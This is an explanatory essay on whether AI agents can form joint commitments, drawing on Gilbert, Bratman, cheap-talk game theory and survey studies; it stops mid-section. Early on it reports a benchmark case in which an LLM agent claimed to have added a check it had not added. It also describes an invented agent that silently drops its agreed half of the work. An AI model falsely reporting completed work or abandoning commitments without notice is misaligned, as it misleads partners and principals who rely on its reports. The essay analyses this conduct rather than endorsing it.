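# Can AI agents form joint commitments, and does cooperation require them?

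## What a joint commitment is, and the two questions about AI agents

A joint commitment is a commitment that two or more parties make together and that, on the standard account, none of them can cancel alone. For example, if two people agree to carry a table upstairs and one leaves halfway, the other has grounds for complaint that a passer-by lacks. Philosophers have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether such commitments are part of acting together or something people usually add to it, and psychologists have looked for them in young children and great apes. The question now arises for AI systems too, because some of them divide up work and message each other about who will do what.

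For example, two companies use the same document program, and either is allowed to change its code. Both want the program to handle a new file format, so each sets an AI agent to work on it. Agent A proposes that it write the code that opens files in the new format and that agent B write the code that saves them. B replies, "Agreed." A writes its half. B starts its half but then switches to another task without telling A. Once A's code is added to the program, users can open files in the new format but cannot save them.

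A and B are LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. It reasons, calls a tool such as a text editor, reads the result and continues. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, so A and B have different principals.

The example is invented, but a similar case has occurred. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of LLM agents coding tasks in which each agent had to build one feature of the same program. One agent promised to add a "bypass check" at particular lines and later reported that it had done so. When the two agents' changes were merged, the check was missing. The partner had relied on the report in its own work. It could exchange messages with the first agent but could not see that agent's copy of the code, so it had only the promise to go by.

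### Intention, promise and joint commitment

How bad B's silence is depends on what the agents had said to each other beforehand. Suppose first that they had exchanged no messages and B had planned to write the saving code. B then had a personal intention. An intention commits an agent in a sense, because an agent that reconsidered its plans at every step would finish nothing. But B formed the intention alone and can drop it alone, and A has no complaint if it does. According to *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of promises that LLM agents have no means of keeping, early work on software agents used "commitment" to mean an agent's persistence in its own intentions, and the word only later came to mean a social relation between agents.

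Now suppose that B had told A, "I'll write the saving code by noon." That is a promise, and it creates a directed obligation: B owes the code to A in particular, and A may demand it and complain if it does not come. A also has the power of release, which means A can cancel the obligation by saying that the code is no longer needed. Standing is the position from which a party may demand, complain or cancel, and it is different from rank. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent that works as an office assistant and has promised Alice to book a room. If a colleague tells it "don't book it", the promise to Alice remains in force, even if the colleague is her manager, unless Alice or the rules of the workplace have given that person the power to decide.

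A and B made something closer to a joint commitment. According to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2021), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, two parties form a basic joint commitment when each openly expresses its readiness to be committed together with the other, under common knowledge. Afterwards, neither A nor B can cancel the commitment without the other's agreement, unless they had a special understanding that allowed it.

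A joint commitment differs from a pair of promises, one in each direction. If A and B exchange promises, A can release B and still be bound by its own promise until B releases A, because the two obligations are separate. A joint commitment is a single commitment that both have made, and each party's individual obligation lasts exactly as long as that commitment does. The difference is easier to see with three parties. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) considers three people deciding whether to go to a party. If each pair settles the matter in private instead of in the group chat, each person has a commitment to each of the others, but the group of three has no joint commitment.

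The group chat matters because it creates common knowledge. Something is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Each student may know this and think that nobody else does. Once a student announces it aloud, each knows that the rest know too. The open exchange of messages between A and B has the same effect as the announcement. If each company had privately told its own agent how the work would be split, both agents would have known the plan, but neither could have counted on the other knowing it.

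### What "cooperation" can mean

Whether cooperation requires joint commitment depends on which of several things "cooperation" refers to.

In the loosest sense, agents cooperate when what each does benefits the other. If A and B had never been in touch, and each had written its half because its own company wanted it, both companies would still gain without any commitment. Game theory uses the word in a similarly loose sense. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get LLM agents to cooperate, defines the cooperative act as one in which the agent gives something up and the group gains more than the agent loses. This definition doesn't require a shared aim. In an experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with separately assigned tasks succeeded jointly by using a memory store that nobody had told them was shared.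 They may have had no shared aim, since the paper notes that its measure doesn't establish that they intended to coordinate.

Cooperation can also mean joint action, which is doing something together rather than side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case from the philosopher John Searle. Rain starts in a park and several people run to the same shelter, each to get dry. On another day the same people make exactly the same movements as members of a dance company performing in the park. They are acting together only in the second case. Because the movements are the same in both, Searle located the difference in what the dancers intend. Most philosophers since have agreed that joint action involves some kind of shared intention, but they disagree about what a shared intention consists in. A and B would be acting together in this sense if each worked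 towards the whole change, fitted its code to the other's and adjusted when the other's plans shifted.

In the most demanding sense, the agents act together and each also owes it to the other to do its part. B's silence wrongs A only in this sense. In the other senses, it may inconvenience A, surprise A or waste A's effort, but A has no special claim on B.

So cooperation does not require joint commitment if it means only mutual benefit. If it means joint action in which each party owes the other their part, it requires joint commitment almost by definition, although a philosopher could still explain those obligations without a distinct notion of joint commitment, by appealing to ordinary promises or to the moral duty not to let down someone who relies on you. The main dispute is about plain joint action, and whether two agents can share an intention and carry it out together while neither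 owes the other anything.

The terms used in the research do not match these distinctions. Khatua and colleagues, for instance, call work towards a shared goal "collaboration" and reserve "cooperation" for cases where an agent may also help with things outside its own responsibility. A finding that LLM agents do or do not "cooperate" can therefore bear on any of the three questions, depending on what the experimenters measured.

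### Why an agent might drop its half, and what talk can do about it

B may have dropped its half because of a fault or a full memory, or because doing so left its company better off. Suppose the program is worth 1 unit to each company as it stands, 5 with either half of the change, and 8 with both. Writing a half uses computing time that costs the agent's company 5 units. If both agents write their halves, each company ends up with 8 − 5 = 3. If only A writes, A's company gets 5 − 5 = 0 and B's company gets 5, since it pays no writing cost. If neither writes, each company has 1. In each cell of the table, the first number is for A's company and the second is for B's.

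| | B writes its half | B drops its half |
|---|---|---|
| A writes its half | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A drops its half | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and common gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the payoffs: the reward when both cooperate (3), the temptation for defecting alone (5), the punishment when both defect (1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Any numbers work if temptation is highest, followed by reward, punishment and the sucker's payoff. These values are a common choice, and *Play Contexts and Generic Prisoner's Dilemma*, from the documentation of the Axelrod software library, lists them as the library's defaults.

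Whatever B does, A's company gets more if A drops its half. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B writes, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. The same holds for B. Two agents that each care only about their own principal's payoff will therefore both drop their halves, leaving each company with 1 instead of 3. An agent defects when it fails to do its part for the sake of some gain, while the other party does its own part or is relying on the agent to do so. If B simply forgets to write its half, it has not defected, though the two can look the same to A.

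The agents did talk beforehand, but only in the form economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define this as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages", and they show that such messages can still achieve a good deal when interests are aligned. They apply two tests to a statement about what the speaker will do. The first is whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it was true. The second is whether the speaker would have reason to carry it out if the listener believed it. A's message "I'll take the opening code" passes both tests, provided that both agents mean to do some work, because neither company gains if the two write the same half. B's message "I will do my half" fails both, because B would like A to believe it whatever B intends, and B still does better by dropping out once A believes it. Talk can therefore settle who does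 which part, but with these payoffs it cannot make it credible that either agent will do any part.

If B treats "Agreed" as a binding commitment, it has a reason, not included in the table's payoffs, to write the saving code. Farrell and Rabin note that people in experiments with moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate provided that the other person does, which the payoffs alone do not predict.

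### The markers, and what they could show

Nobody can observe a joint commitment directly. What an experimenter can observe is behaviour that would make sense if an agent took itself to owe its partner something, or to have something owing to it. A behaviour that serves as evidence in this way is a marker. Six of them apply to children, apes and LLM agents alike:

- Persisting after one's own reward is secured. A's company turns out to need only the opening of files, which already works, and A keeps at the job until saving works too.
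- Re-engaging a partner who stops. A notices that no new code has come from B and writes to get B going again, when it could have given up or done everything itself.
- Protesting at defection. A objects to B, as the one who let it down, and does not just log a fault.
- Asking leave before stopping. B receives more urgent work and asks A whether it may stop.
- Honouring what was never stated. The agents never discussed how to store dates, but A has been relying on the way B began doing it, and B keeps to that way. A commitment that arises like this, from what the parties do together with no explicit agreement, is an implicit commitment.
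- Repairing a lapse. B acknowledges that it dropped its half, tells A what is missing, and finishes the work or makes up for it in some other way.

Each of these has a simpler explanation. A might write to B only because it needs the code, much as someone presses a lift button a second time. B might ask permission to stop because its instructions tell it to be polite. Asking permission and protesting are closest to the definition of a joint commitment, under which each party needs the other's agreement to stop and has the standing to complain. Still, a single instance is weak evidence. Better evidence would come from comparing how the agent treats a partner who agreed to the task with how it treats one who merely happened to be working next to it.

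Experiments can show whether AI agents display the markers. A separate question is whether displaying them would make an agent a party to a joint commitment, one who can owe, be owed and grant release. Counting apologies and protests cannot answer that question on its own. Someone who agrees to a walk and then leaves without a word shows none of the markers but still owes the other person an explanation. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing in which people apologise, object and ask permission, so it could produce all six behaviours without owing anybody anything. When B wrote "Agreed", B may have taken on an obligation, or its principal, the company it acts for, may have. Or perhaps no one did, and A received only a prediction of what B would do. A's company will want to know which, because it needs to know whom to hold to the agreement. It may care much less whether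 B is a party in the philosopher's sense, so long as B reliably does what a party would do.

Five positions recur in the debate. Gilbert holds that acting together means acting in light of a joint commitment, so obligations between the parties are part of joint action itself. Bratman (2022), in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, holds that the interlocking intentions of individual planners are enough, and that obligations normally accompany acting together but are not part of what it is. The psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that joint commitments grow out of shared intentionality, a capacity and motivation to share goals, attention and plans with others that he takes to be unique to humans (his theory is summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A functional view, rooted in the theory of software agents, identifies a commitment by the rules for creating, fulfilling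 and cancelling it, so any system that follows the rules can have one. On the incentives view, which Tewolde and colleagues tested, repeated dealings, reputations, mediators or enforced contracts can sustain cooperation even among entirely selfish agents.

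## Gilbert's view that acting together creates obligations

Margaret Gilbert's standard example of acting together is a walk. In the original version, from *Walking Together* (1990), Jack and Sue are out walking when Jack starts to draw ahead, and it would be odd if he did not notice. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, in *Normativity in joint action* (2019), quote a later version in which Heinrich claps his hand to his brow, says "Oh No!" and strides away from Andrea. Andrea may not mind that he has gone, but she understands that leaving like that was a mistake because they were walking together. She may call him back. Heinrich could have asked whether she minded. If they had merely happened to be walking side by side, there would have been nothing for him to ask or for her to complain about.

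Gilbert takes such reactions as evidence of what acting together is. Other philosophers explain acting together in terms of what each participant intends, but she starts with a commitment that the participants make together, which on her account creates the obligations.

### How two people make one commitment

Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, starts from an ordinary decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and is annoyed with herself when she notices. She has made an error even if she picked the café on a whim, because her decision gave her sufficient reason to go there and she had not changed her mind. Because she made the decision alone, she can cancel it without anyone else's agreement.

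A joint commitment is created by two people's wills rather than one person's. Suppose Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's". By openly expressing their readiness to each other, they become jointly committed. Gilbert denies that they have exchanged conditional resolutions of the form "I will if you will", because two personal commitments, however closely linked, would leave each person free to drop their own. Since Bob and Lily made this commitment together, they can only cancel it together.

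People can share an intention without making an explicit agreement. In an example from *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009), Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. From then on they share an intention to go, although neither has proposed anything to the other.

The parties commit to doing something "as a body". Gilbert means that they are to emulate, as far as they can through their individual actions, a single body that intends to do it. If Sally and Tim intend to go for a walk, they are to produce together one walk with two people in it. The same applies to beliefs. In Gilbert's example, Betty and Joe have jointly committed to the view that Joe has a great gift for mathematics. Betty must then not look amazed when he says that he will soon prove an important theorem, whatever she privately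 thinks of his chances. Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed a "plural subject", but she does not mean that they form a group mind.

### Three tests for an account of shared intention

Gilbert proposes three criteria that any account of shared intention should meet, and she draws two of them from one story. Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to do some shopping. When Queenie slows down, Rom says "Can you hurry up a bit?" and she says "Sorry!" Later she stops and announces that she is not going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that. If anyone asked him why not, "We're on our way to the shops!" would be a complete answer.

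Under the *obligation criterion*, each party to a shared intention owes it to the others to act as the intention requires. Rom's remark about hurrying is both a demand and a mild rebuke, and Queenie concedes by apologizing that he has the standing to make it. Gilbert uses "owe" in a strong sense. Queenie's walking on is in some way already Rom's before she does it, so he can demand it as his own. An armed robber can order people to hand over their money, but he cannot demand it in this sense. Having the standing to rebuke someone also differs from being justified in doing so. If a rebuke would cause Queenie a grave physical crisis, Rom would still have the standing to make it, but he would usually be wrong to do so.

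Under the *concurrence criterion*, nobody may change, cancel or leave the shared intention without the agreement of the others, unless the parties have some special background understanding. Queenie would have met this requirement by asking "Do you mind if I stop here?" instead of making her announcement. If Rom had agreed before they set out that she could stop whenever she felt like it, she could have stopped without further agreement from him.

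The most surprising is the *disjunction criterion*, under which people can share an intention even when none of them has a matching personal intention. In the supporting example, Olive recounts that she and Ned planned to hike to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realised that the climb would be too much for him and decided to go only halfway, but he put off telling her. They then met Pam, who asked how far they intended to go, and Olive replied that their intention was to hike to the top, "as indeed it was". Gilbert sees no inconsistency in this report, and would see none even if Olive had also secretly decided to turn back.

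These criteria are a problem for accounts that build shared intentions out of personal ones. People can drop a personal intention whenever they like, and they don't owe it to anyone to carry it out. A set of personal intentions therefore doesn't seem to explain why Queenie needs Rom's agreement or why he may tell her to hurry. A joint commitment explains both, and it can persist even after the people who made it lose their personal intentions.

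### Why the obligations are not moral ones

A simpler explanation would be that Queenie has led Rom to rely on her, and that it is wrong to let down people who rely on you. Gilbert replies that reliance and expectation are effects of a shared intention, whereas Rom justifies himself by pointing to the shared intention itself. Gilbert also argues that a moral principle about reliance would show at most that Queenie is morally required to keep walking, not that she owes this to Rom and that he may claim it.

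She also points to shared intentions to do wrong. Suppose Ulrich and Vance jointly commit to doing something evil. On her account, each owes it to the other to do his part, although neither ought to do it all things considered. Morality does not require either of them to go ahead, so the obligation must be of another kind. She treats coercion the same way. If someone threatens to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis tomorrow, and you say "Okay, let's do it!", she thinks you owe them the game, even though you may be entirely right not to turn up and they may be wrong to rebuke you. Bratman's intuition is that the person making the threat has no entitlement at all.

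This makes it hard to say what would show that the obligation exists. In the tennis case, other considerations override it, and the person to whom you owe the game may have no business mentioning it. Gilbert's evidence is that people in such situations would probably still accept the other party's standing to complain, which is a claim about how people think.

Gilbert explains agreements and promises in terms of joint commitment, whereas many philosophers would explain the obligations of walking together by finding a tacit promise in the walk. An agreement, according to Gilbert, is a joint commitment to endorse a plan as a body, such as the plan that Anna and Marco will stay where they are until six o'clock. This would explain why their agreement gives each of them the right to demand that the other stay, whatever the merits of staying. As Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2021) summarise her view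 in *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action*, a promise is also a joint commitment, one that the parties create explicitly and that specifies actions for only one of them. They note that Gilbert recognises a difficulty with this account, since the person who receives a promise can release the promisor without the promisor's agreement, while a joint commitment normally takes both parties to cancel. If the theory works, a single notion accounts for walks, agreements and promises. Because the theory uses the same notion for all three, evidence about walks can also count against her theory of promises.

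### Whether the intention survives Ned's change of mind

Bratman disagrees with Gilbert's reading of the hill story. He writes that "once Ned has changed his mind they no longer have a shared intention" (quoted in Michael and Butterfill 2022, *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*). For Bratman, Olive's answer to Pam was sincere but false.

Gilbert's second argument does not depend on the story. Bratman accepts that people can make a binding agreement without intending to keep it. Gilbert argues that once two people have agreed to go to the library, either can properly say "We intend to go to the library", whatever each of them personally intends, so a shared intention cannot depend on personal ones. Bratman takes the same fact to show that an agreement is not enough for a shared intention, so Gilbert's argument will persuade only those who already find it natural to say that the pair intends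 to go as soon as they agree. Gilbert also objects, in *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, that shared intentions of Bratman's kind have a stability problem.

Both philosophers could say that Ned should have told Olive. They disagree about whether he is bound by a shared intention that still exists or by an agreement he no longer intends to keep. Olive's phrase "our plan" fits either description. The case is therefore better evidence that obligations survive a private change of mind than that shared intentions do.

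Michael and Butterfill tested this view on people with no stake in the theory. In their first experiment, 92 people each read one of three stories and rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. In the first story, Ned and Olive are hiking towards the top of a hill. In the second, both have secretly decided to turn back. In the third, Olive is hiking alone and meets Ned by chance. Each story ends with Olive telling Pam, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." On Gilbert's view, her statement should seem about as accurate in the second story as in the first. Its average accuracy rating was 4.56 in the first story, 2.43 in the second and 2.86 in the third. Ratings of whether the two had a commitment to reach the top followed the same pattern, at 4.08, 2.43 and 2.89. A second experiment, with 91 people and the wording "We will walk to the top of the hill", gave similar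 results.

The results of the third experiment fit Gilbert's view better. Its 63 participants read about Roz and Dan, who have decided to play a five-set tennis match. The average rating for "We are playing a 5-set match" was 3.88 when neither had privately decided to stop early and 3.47 when both had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ratings of their commitment still fell, from 3.70 to 2.83.

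None of the three experiments tested Ned's change of mind on its own. Michael and Butterfill concede that Gilbert might be wrong about cases where both people give up but right about cases where only one does. Another weakness is that they asked whether Ned and Olive had "an obligation to walk to the top of the hill", but not whether they owed it to each other. The answers did not differ significantly between the stories in any experiment, even between the plain hike and the chance meeting. This is still awkward for Gilbert. She holds that people who share an intention understand that they have these obligations, so she cannot simply dismiss what ordinary people think.

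### Whether people expect a request or only a word of warning

The other surveys test cases closer to Gilbert's example of two people walking together. In the 2019 studies, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar gave American adults short stories in which one of two people leaves, and asked for ratings from 0 to 6. In one story, two men are breaking into a cash machine when the one holding the bag walks off. The median rating for his obligation to notify the other was 5. It was 0 in a comparison story, in which two people in a queue grab banknotes that a faulty machine is spraying out. This supports Gilbert's claim that partners in wrongdoing owe each other something, although an obligation to notify an accomplice demands much less than an obligation to finish the robbery with him.

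In their other stories, too, people thought that someone who leaves a joint activity should say so. Under Gilbert's concurrence criterion, the person leaving also needs the other's agreement. In 2021 Gomez-Lavin and Rachar tested this with 214 American adults, using four versions of a story in which two people walk down a street until one of them leaves. They asked to what extent the two were acting together and whether the one leaving had to seek permission.

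| Version of the walk | Acting together (median, 0–6) | Has to seek permission (median, 0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people happen to walk side by side | 1 | 0 |
| They spot each other and chat | 2.5 | 0 |
| They also laugh and keep pace | 4 | 1 |
| They exchange explicit promises | 4 | 3 |

Ratings for an obligation to seek permission rose clearly only when the walkers had promised. In a follow-up with 192 people, who all read the version with the chat, the median rating was 5 for an obligation to notify and 1 for an obligation to seek permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that people link notice with acting together and permission with promising. If so, the theory of joint commitment describes promising better than walking together, and Gilbert cannot easily use it to explain both.

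Löhr (2022), in *Recent Experimental Philosophy on Joint Action*, criticised these studies, partly for their wording. The researchers had asked whether the walker "should" notify but whether he "has to" seek permission, and people may agree to the weaker phrase more readily. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (2023), in *Response to Löhr*, therefore asked 101 new participants whether the walker "should" seek permission. The median rating was close to 0 after a chat and 4 after a promise, and neither set of ratings differed significantly from those for the old wording.

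Gilbert has a better reply, because she does not insist that the request be explicit. In ordinary life "I'd better be off" often works as a request, since the speaker pauses for an "of course" before going. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar acknowledge that this blurs the line between telling and asking. In a clearer test, the other person would answer "No, please stay", and participants would judge whether the walker may go anyway. Their answers may also depend on where they are from. Michael (2025), in *Experiencing coordination and commitment in joint action*, cites a finding that Indian participants were ten times as likely as British ones to see an obligation to persist in a casual everyday interaction.

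For now, the surveys favour Gilbert's claim that people who act together owe each other something, which other philosophers also accept. They give little support to her more distinctive claim that nobody may leave without the others' agreement.

### Saboteurs and shoppers

Bratman's best-known counterexample is a pair of singers who value their duet but openly tell each other that either may change their mind. They seem to share an intention while owing each other nothing. Gilbert answers that they have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations, which presupposes that they have some. Her answer is coherent, but she could give it in almost any case where people plainly feel free to leave.

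Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, designed two cases to avoid such replies. In the first, a wartime government asks for volunteers to build a bridge, and every volunteer is secretly a conscientious objector. They all agree to do their part, but each then sabotages the work by losing equipment and mixing concrete badly, so the bridge is never finished. On Gilbert's view, the volunteers should be jointly committed because they openly expressed readiness, yet they never shared an intention to build the bridge.

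Gilbert can point out that she requires real readiness as well as its expression. But Kopec and Miller can change the story so that the volunteers are sincere at the start and turn to sabotage only when they learn that the war is unjust. The case is then like the hill story, but with more people. Gilbert would presumably say that the volunteers still share the intention and are violating it. The people Michael and Butterfill surveyed would probably agree with the official, since they did not think that two hikers with secret plans to turn back still intended to reach the top.

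In the second case, which is the reverse of the first, a shop manager offers two strangers a $500 gift certificate each if they can bring the ingredients for an ice cream sundae to a checkout within twenty seconds. The ingredients are on opposite sides of the shop. The buzzer sounds before the strangers can speak, and each sprints to the nearer side, looking back to check that the other is doing the same. They succeed, and it seems clear that they did it together. But Kopec and Miller argue that if one of them had wandered off to do her usual shopping, the other would have had no standing to rebuke her, since she never agreed to take part. Anyone who feels otherwise may be thinking of an ordinary moral duty to help people when doing so takes little effort. To keep that duty from affecting our judgment, they suggest replacing the gift certificate with a mention over the loudspeaker.

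Gilbert's most promising reply is that the shoppers did express readiness. Jake and Kirsten needed only glances to do so, and the shoppers exchanged glances too. But a shopper might look back only to find out whether running is worth the effort. Gilbert's account needs a way to tell whether someone who glances at another person is making a commitment or just gathering information, and her examples leave this to the reader's judgement. The shoppers are a harder case for her than the saboteurs, because they seem to meet every requirement for acting together before either has taken on an obligation.

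### What the account would require of agents A and B

Suppose a language model can have the readiness that Gilbert requires, which is open to dispute, and B has replied "Agreed" to A's proposal for dividing the work. If both are ready to be committed and the exchange is common knowledge between them, they are now jointly committed to adding the new file format as a body. There is no joint commitment if B's software discarded A's message and sent an automatic acknowledgement.

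From then on, they must act as much like a single developer with that intention as two agents can. B's code must save files that A's code can open, even though neither mentioned it. If A proposes a sensible layout for the file, B may not turn it down on a whim, because Gilbert holds that a shared intention already commits the parties not to reject one another's reasonable proposals capriciously. A also may not give B's half to a faster agent while B is still working on it, unless B agrees.

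When more urgent work arrives, B needs A's permission before it stops. If A refuses, B remains committed. B might still be right to switch, for instance to fix a fault that is destroying customers' files, but it would still owe A the saving code, and A could complain. An order from B's company would also give B a reason to stop, perhaps a decisive one, but would not release B, because the commitment is between A and B. The companies could avoid this by having the agents agree at the start that either company may reassign its agent at any time. A would then have given its agreement in advance, as Rom could have done for Queenie.

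In the example, B simply switches tasks, which on Gilbert's account breaks the commitment without ending it. A may demand the saving code and rebuke B for dropping it, and B would acknowledge A's standing to do so by apologising and going back to work. A message from B saying "I'm stopping now" would satisfy the obligation that most of Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's participants recognised, but not the one Gilbert describes. To distinguish the two obligations in LLM agents, an experimenter would have to let the partner answer "No, finish it first" and see whether the agent keeps working on the task.

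## Bratman's view that interlocking individual plans are enough

Michael Bratman agrees with Gilbert that people who act together usually owe each other something, but he denies that acting together consists in having such obligations. On his account, an agent that can make plans and keep to them already has most of what it needs to act with others. The agent and its partner also need intentions that take each other's intentions into account. Neither has to make a commitment that it cannot cancel alone.

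### What a plan does for a single agent

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. Having this plan gives him the problem of getting an airline ticket and rules out other options, such as a ticket to Paris. He can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. Most plans are incomplete in this way at first, and people fill them in later.

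A rational planner must have plans that can all be carried out together (consistency), must work out the necessary means in time (means-end coherence), and should not reopen a decision without new information (stability). Desires and beliefs do not carry all of these demands. A person can want two incompatible things without being irrational. Bratman (2008) points out in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* that someone who expects to offend people at a party through social awkwardness does not start looking for ways to do it.

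Bratman starts from what a shared intention does, which is to coordinate people's actions and plans and give them a framework for bargaining over how to proceed. If a set of personal intentions would do all this whenever the people who have them are rational, he thinks we have good reason to call that set a shared intention. He claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so other arrangements might also count.

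### The conditions, applied to agents A and B

People can adjust to each other without acting together. Suppose a stranger walks alongside you and a friend down Fifth Avenue, and each of you does what is best given what the others are doing. The stranger may be hoping for a chance to rob you, so you are walking together only with your friend.

In Bratman's 2022 version, A and B share an intention to add the new file format if they meet five conditions:

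1. Each intends that the two of them add the format.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention (interlocking).
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together (mesh), and that each responds to what the other does and plans (mutual responsiveness).
4. Other things equal, each will keep its intention if the other does, and only if the other does (persistence interdependence).
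5. All of this is out in the open between them (common knowledge).

They act together if the shared intention then leads to the result through this mutual responsiveness.

Because A intends that they add the whole format, the saving code is part of A's own goal. If B gets stuck, means-end coherence gives A a reason to help, unless helping is too much of a burden. To avoid circularity, "add the format" must mean something that could also happen without cooperation, such as both halves ending up in the program.

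The interlocking condition excludes what Bratman calls the mafia sense of "we're going for a walk", in which each person plans to twist the other's arm. A would violate it by rewriting B's instructions so that B produced the saving code regardless of what B intended. Mesh excludes subtler manipulation, such as tricking a friend into taking the train to New York when the friend intends to drive. The plans don't have to fit together already, and Bratman notes in his lecture slides that the intention to make them fit can guide the bargaining. The parties can also have different reasons, so A's company might want new customers while B's wants to satisfy an old one.

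Requiring people's plans to mesh completely is demanding. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig describes Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each but misunderstand where Jake is to start. Their plans don't mesh completely, yet they still paint the house together. But the condition is hard to loosen. Ludwig also imagines two gangsters, each ordered to kidnap the other and take him to New York. Each plans to lure the other to the same deserted lot, so their plans mesh until they get there, but they share no intention to travel together. Bratman can keep the strict condition, which excludes the gangsters, because he does not claim that every case of acting together meets it.

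Bratman uses persistence interdependence to explain how A can meet the first condition and intend that both of them add the format, even though B decides for itself whether to write its half. If B will keep its intention as long as A does, A can be confident that they will succeed if A carries on. Bratman gives three possible grounds for this interdependence: the activity may be worthwhile only if both take part, each may be unable to succeed alone, or they may have exchanged promises that oblige each to continue while the other does.

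The payoffs in the example do not provide such a ground, because B's company gains if B stops while A keeps writing. Suppose instead that neither half of the change adds value without the other. A company then gets 8 − 5 = 3 if both agents write, 1 − 5 = −4 if only its own agent writes, and 1 if its own agent does not. Each agent now does best by doing what the other does. With the original payoffs, something else would have to keep B writing, such as a promise that B takes seriously.

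Common knowledge may not be necessary either. In *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, Ludwig (2007) describes two thieves who have agreed not to confess. Under interrogation, each comes to expect that the other will break the pact, but both keep it anyway. Ludwig thinks they frustrate the police together, even though neither believes that the other is doing his part.

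### Where the obligations come from

If B still intends that they add the format but does nothing about its half, it is irrational by the standards of planning. That does not yet mean it has wronged A. To explain the wrong, Bratman appeals to ordinary moral principles about assurance and reliance. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon formulated one such principle to explain why people must keep their promises, and Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, quotes it in full. Applied to B's reply of "Agreed", it has six conditions:

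1. B voluntarily and intentionally leads A to expect that B will write the saving code unless A consents to its not doing so.
2. B knows that A wants to be assured of this.
3. B acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has done so.
4. A knows that B has these beliefs and intentions.
5. B intends A to know this, and knows that A does.
6. A knows that B has this knowledge and intention.

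B must then write the code unless A consents to B stopping or B has some special justification. So if these conditions hold, Bratman can agree with Gilbert that B owes A the code and that A can release B from this obligation. They disagree about whether the obligation comes from a moral principle or from the shared intention itself.

Scanlon also discusses a weaker principle, which requires people who have created an expectation to prevent losses that others would suffer by relying on it. A timely warning can be enough. The two principles fit Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's surveys, in which people associated acting together with giving notice, and promising with getting permission.

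Bratman keeps the obligations separate mainly because he thinks coordination can be explained without them. A cellist keeps in time with the viola player because she intends that they play the piece through plans that mesh, and this explains the coordination whether or not the players also owe each other anything. He also thinks that people sometimes act together without such obligations, as when two acquaintances meet by chance and walk together for a moment, or when people burst into applause without any signal. People carrying out ethnic cleansing can also act together, but if one of them insisted that another needed his permission to leave, Bratman would call the demand "bluff", a word he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Gilbert would disagree, as she does about Ulrich and Vance.

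### Gilbert's two creature-building firms

Gilbert thinks that partners as Bratman describes them can drop out too easily. In her thought experiment, a buyer called Dee wants humanlike creatures that can carry a heavy table up the steps to her house and play string quartets. The Bratman firm offers creatures whose intentions depend on one another's, though each creature keeps control over its own. Dee notices that one of them could be drawn to something else, change its mind and leave. The firm offers to add a moral sense but cannot guarantee the results, since a creature might follow the writer Ayn Rand and conclude that it is free to quit whenever it likes.

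The Gilbert firm's creatures can make joint commitments and understand that none of them can cancel one alone. Dee buys from this firm after it answers her worry that the creatures will live in fear of each other's rebukes. The firm says they don't have to rebuke each other, and will help a partner who falls behind when that is the most efficient course.

Bratman's creatures are steadier than Dee fears, because a rational planner does not reconsider without a reason. But if a better option comes along, it may be rational for a creature to leave, and nothing else in the planning theory would keep it from leaving. Gilbert's creatures can also leave, although they violate a commitment by doing so. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, locates the difference in how the shared state can end. Any party can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by ceasing to intend,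 while a joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to cancel it. Gilbert's creature is more reliable for Dee only if it also cares about keeping its commitments, and the Gilbert firm would have to build in that motive, much as its competitor would have to build in a conscience.

On Bratman's account, the shared intention in the running example ends once B gives up on the format, as in the hill story. Anything B still owes comes from the assurance it gave. Dee's choice shows why someone might want partners who feel bound, but it doesn't show that partners who don't feel bound fail to act together while carrying the table.

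Smith is less convinced by Bratman's claim that his theory is simpler. Bratman objects that Gilbert's joint commitment is a new and unanalysed element. Smith replies that Gilbert can also give a sufficient condition in familiar terms, which is that the parties make an agreement. However, an agreement brings about a joint commitment, whereas Bratman's conditions are an account of what a shared intention consists of.

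### Roth's commitments to one another

Abraham Roth thinks that personal intentions leave out something distinctive of acting together. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast, Sue can criticise him as part of the shared activity, much as a person working alone corrects her own mistakes as part of the work. An outsider can only comment on the walk. Roth calls Jack's commitment to Sue "contralateral", meaning that it holds between participants.

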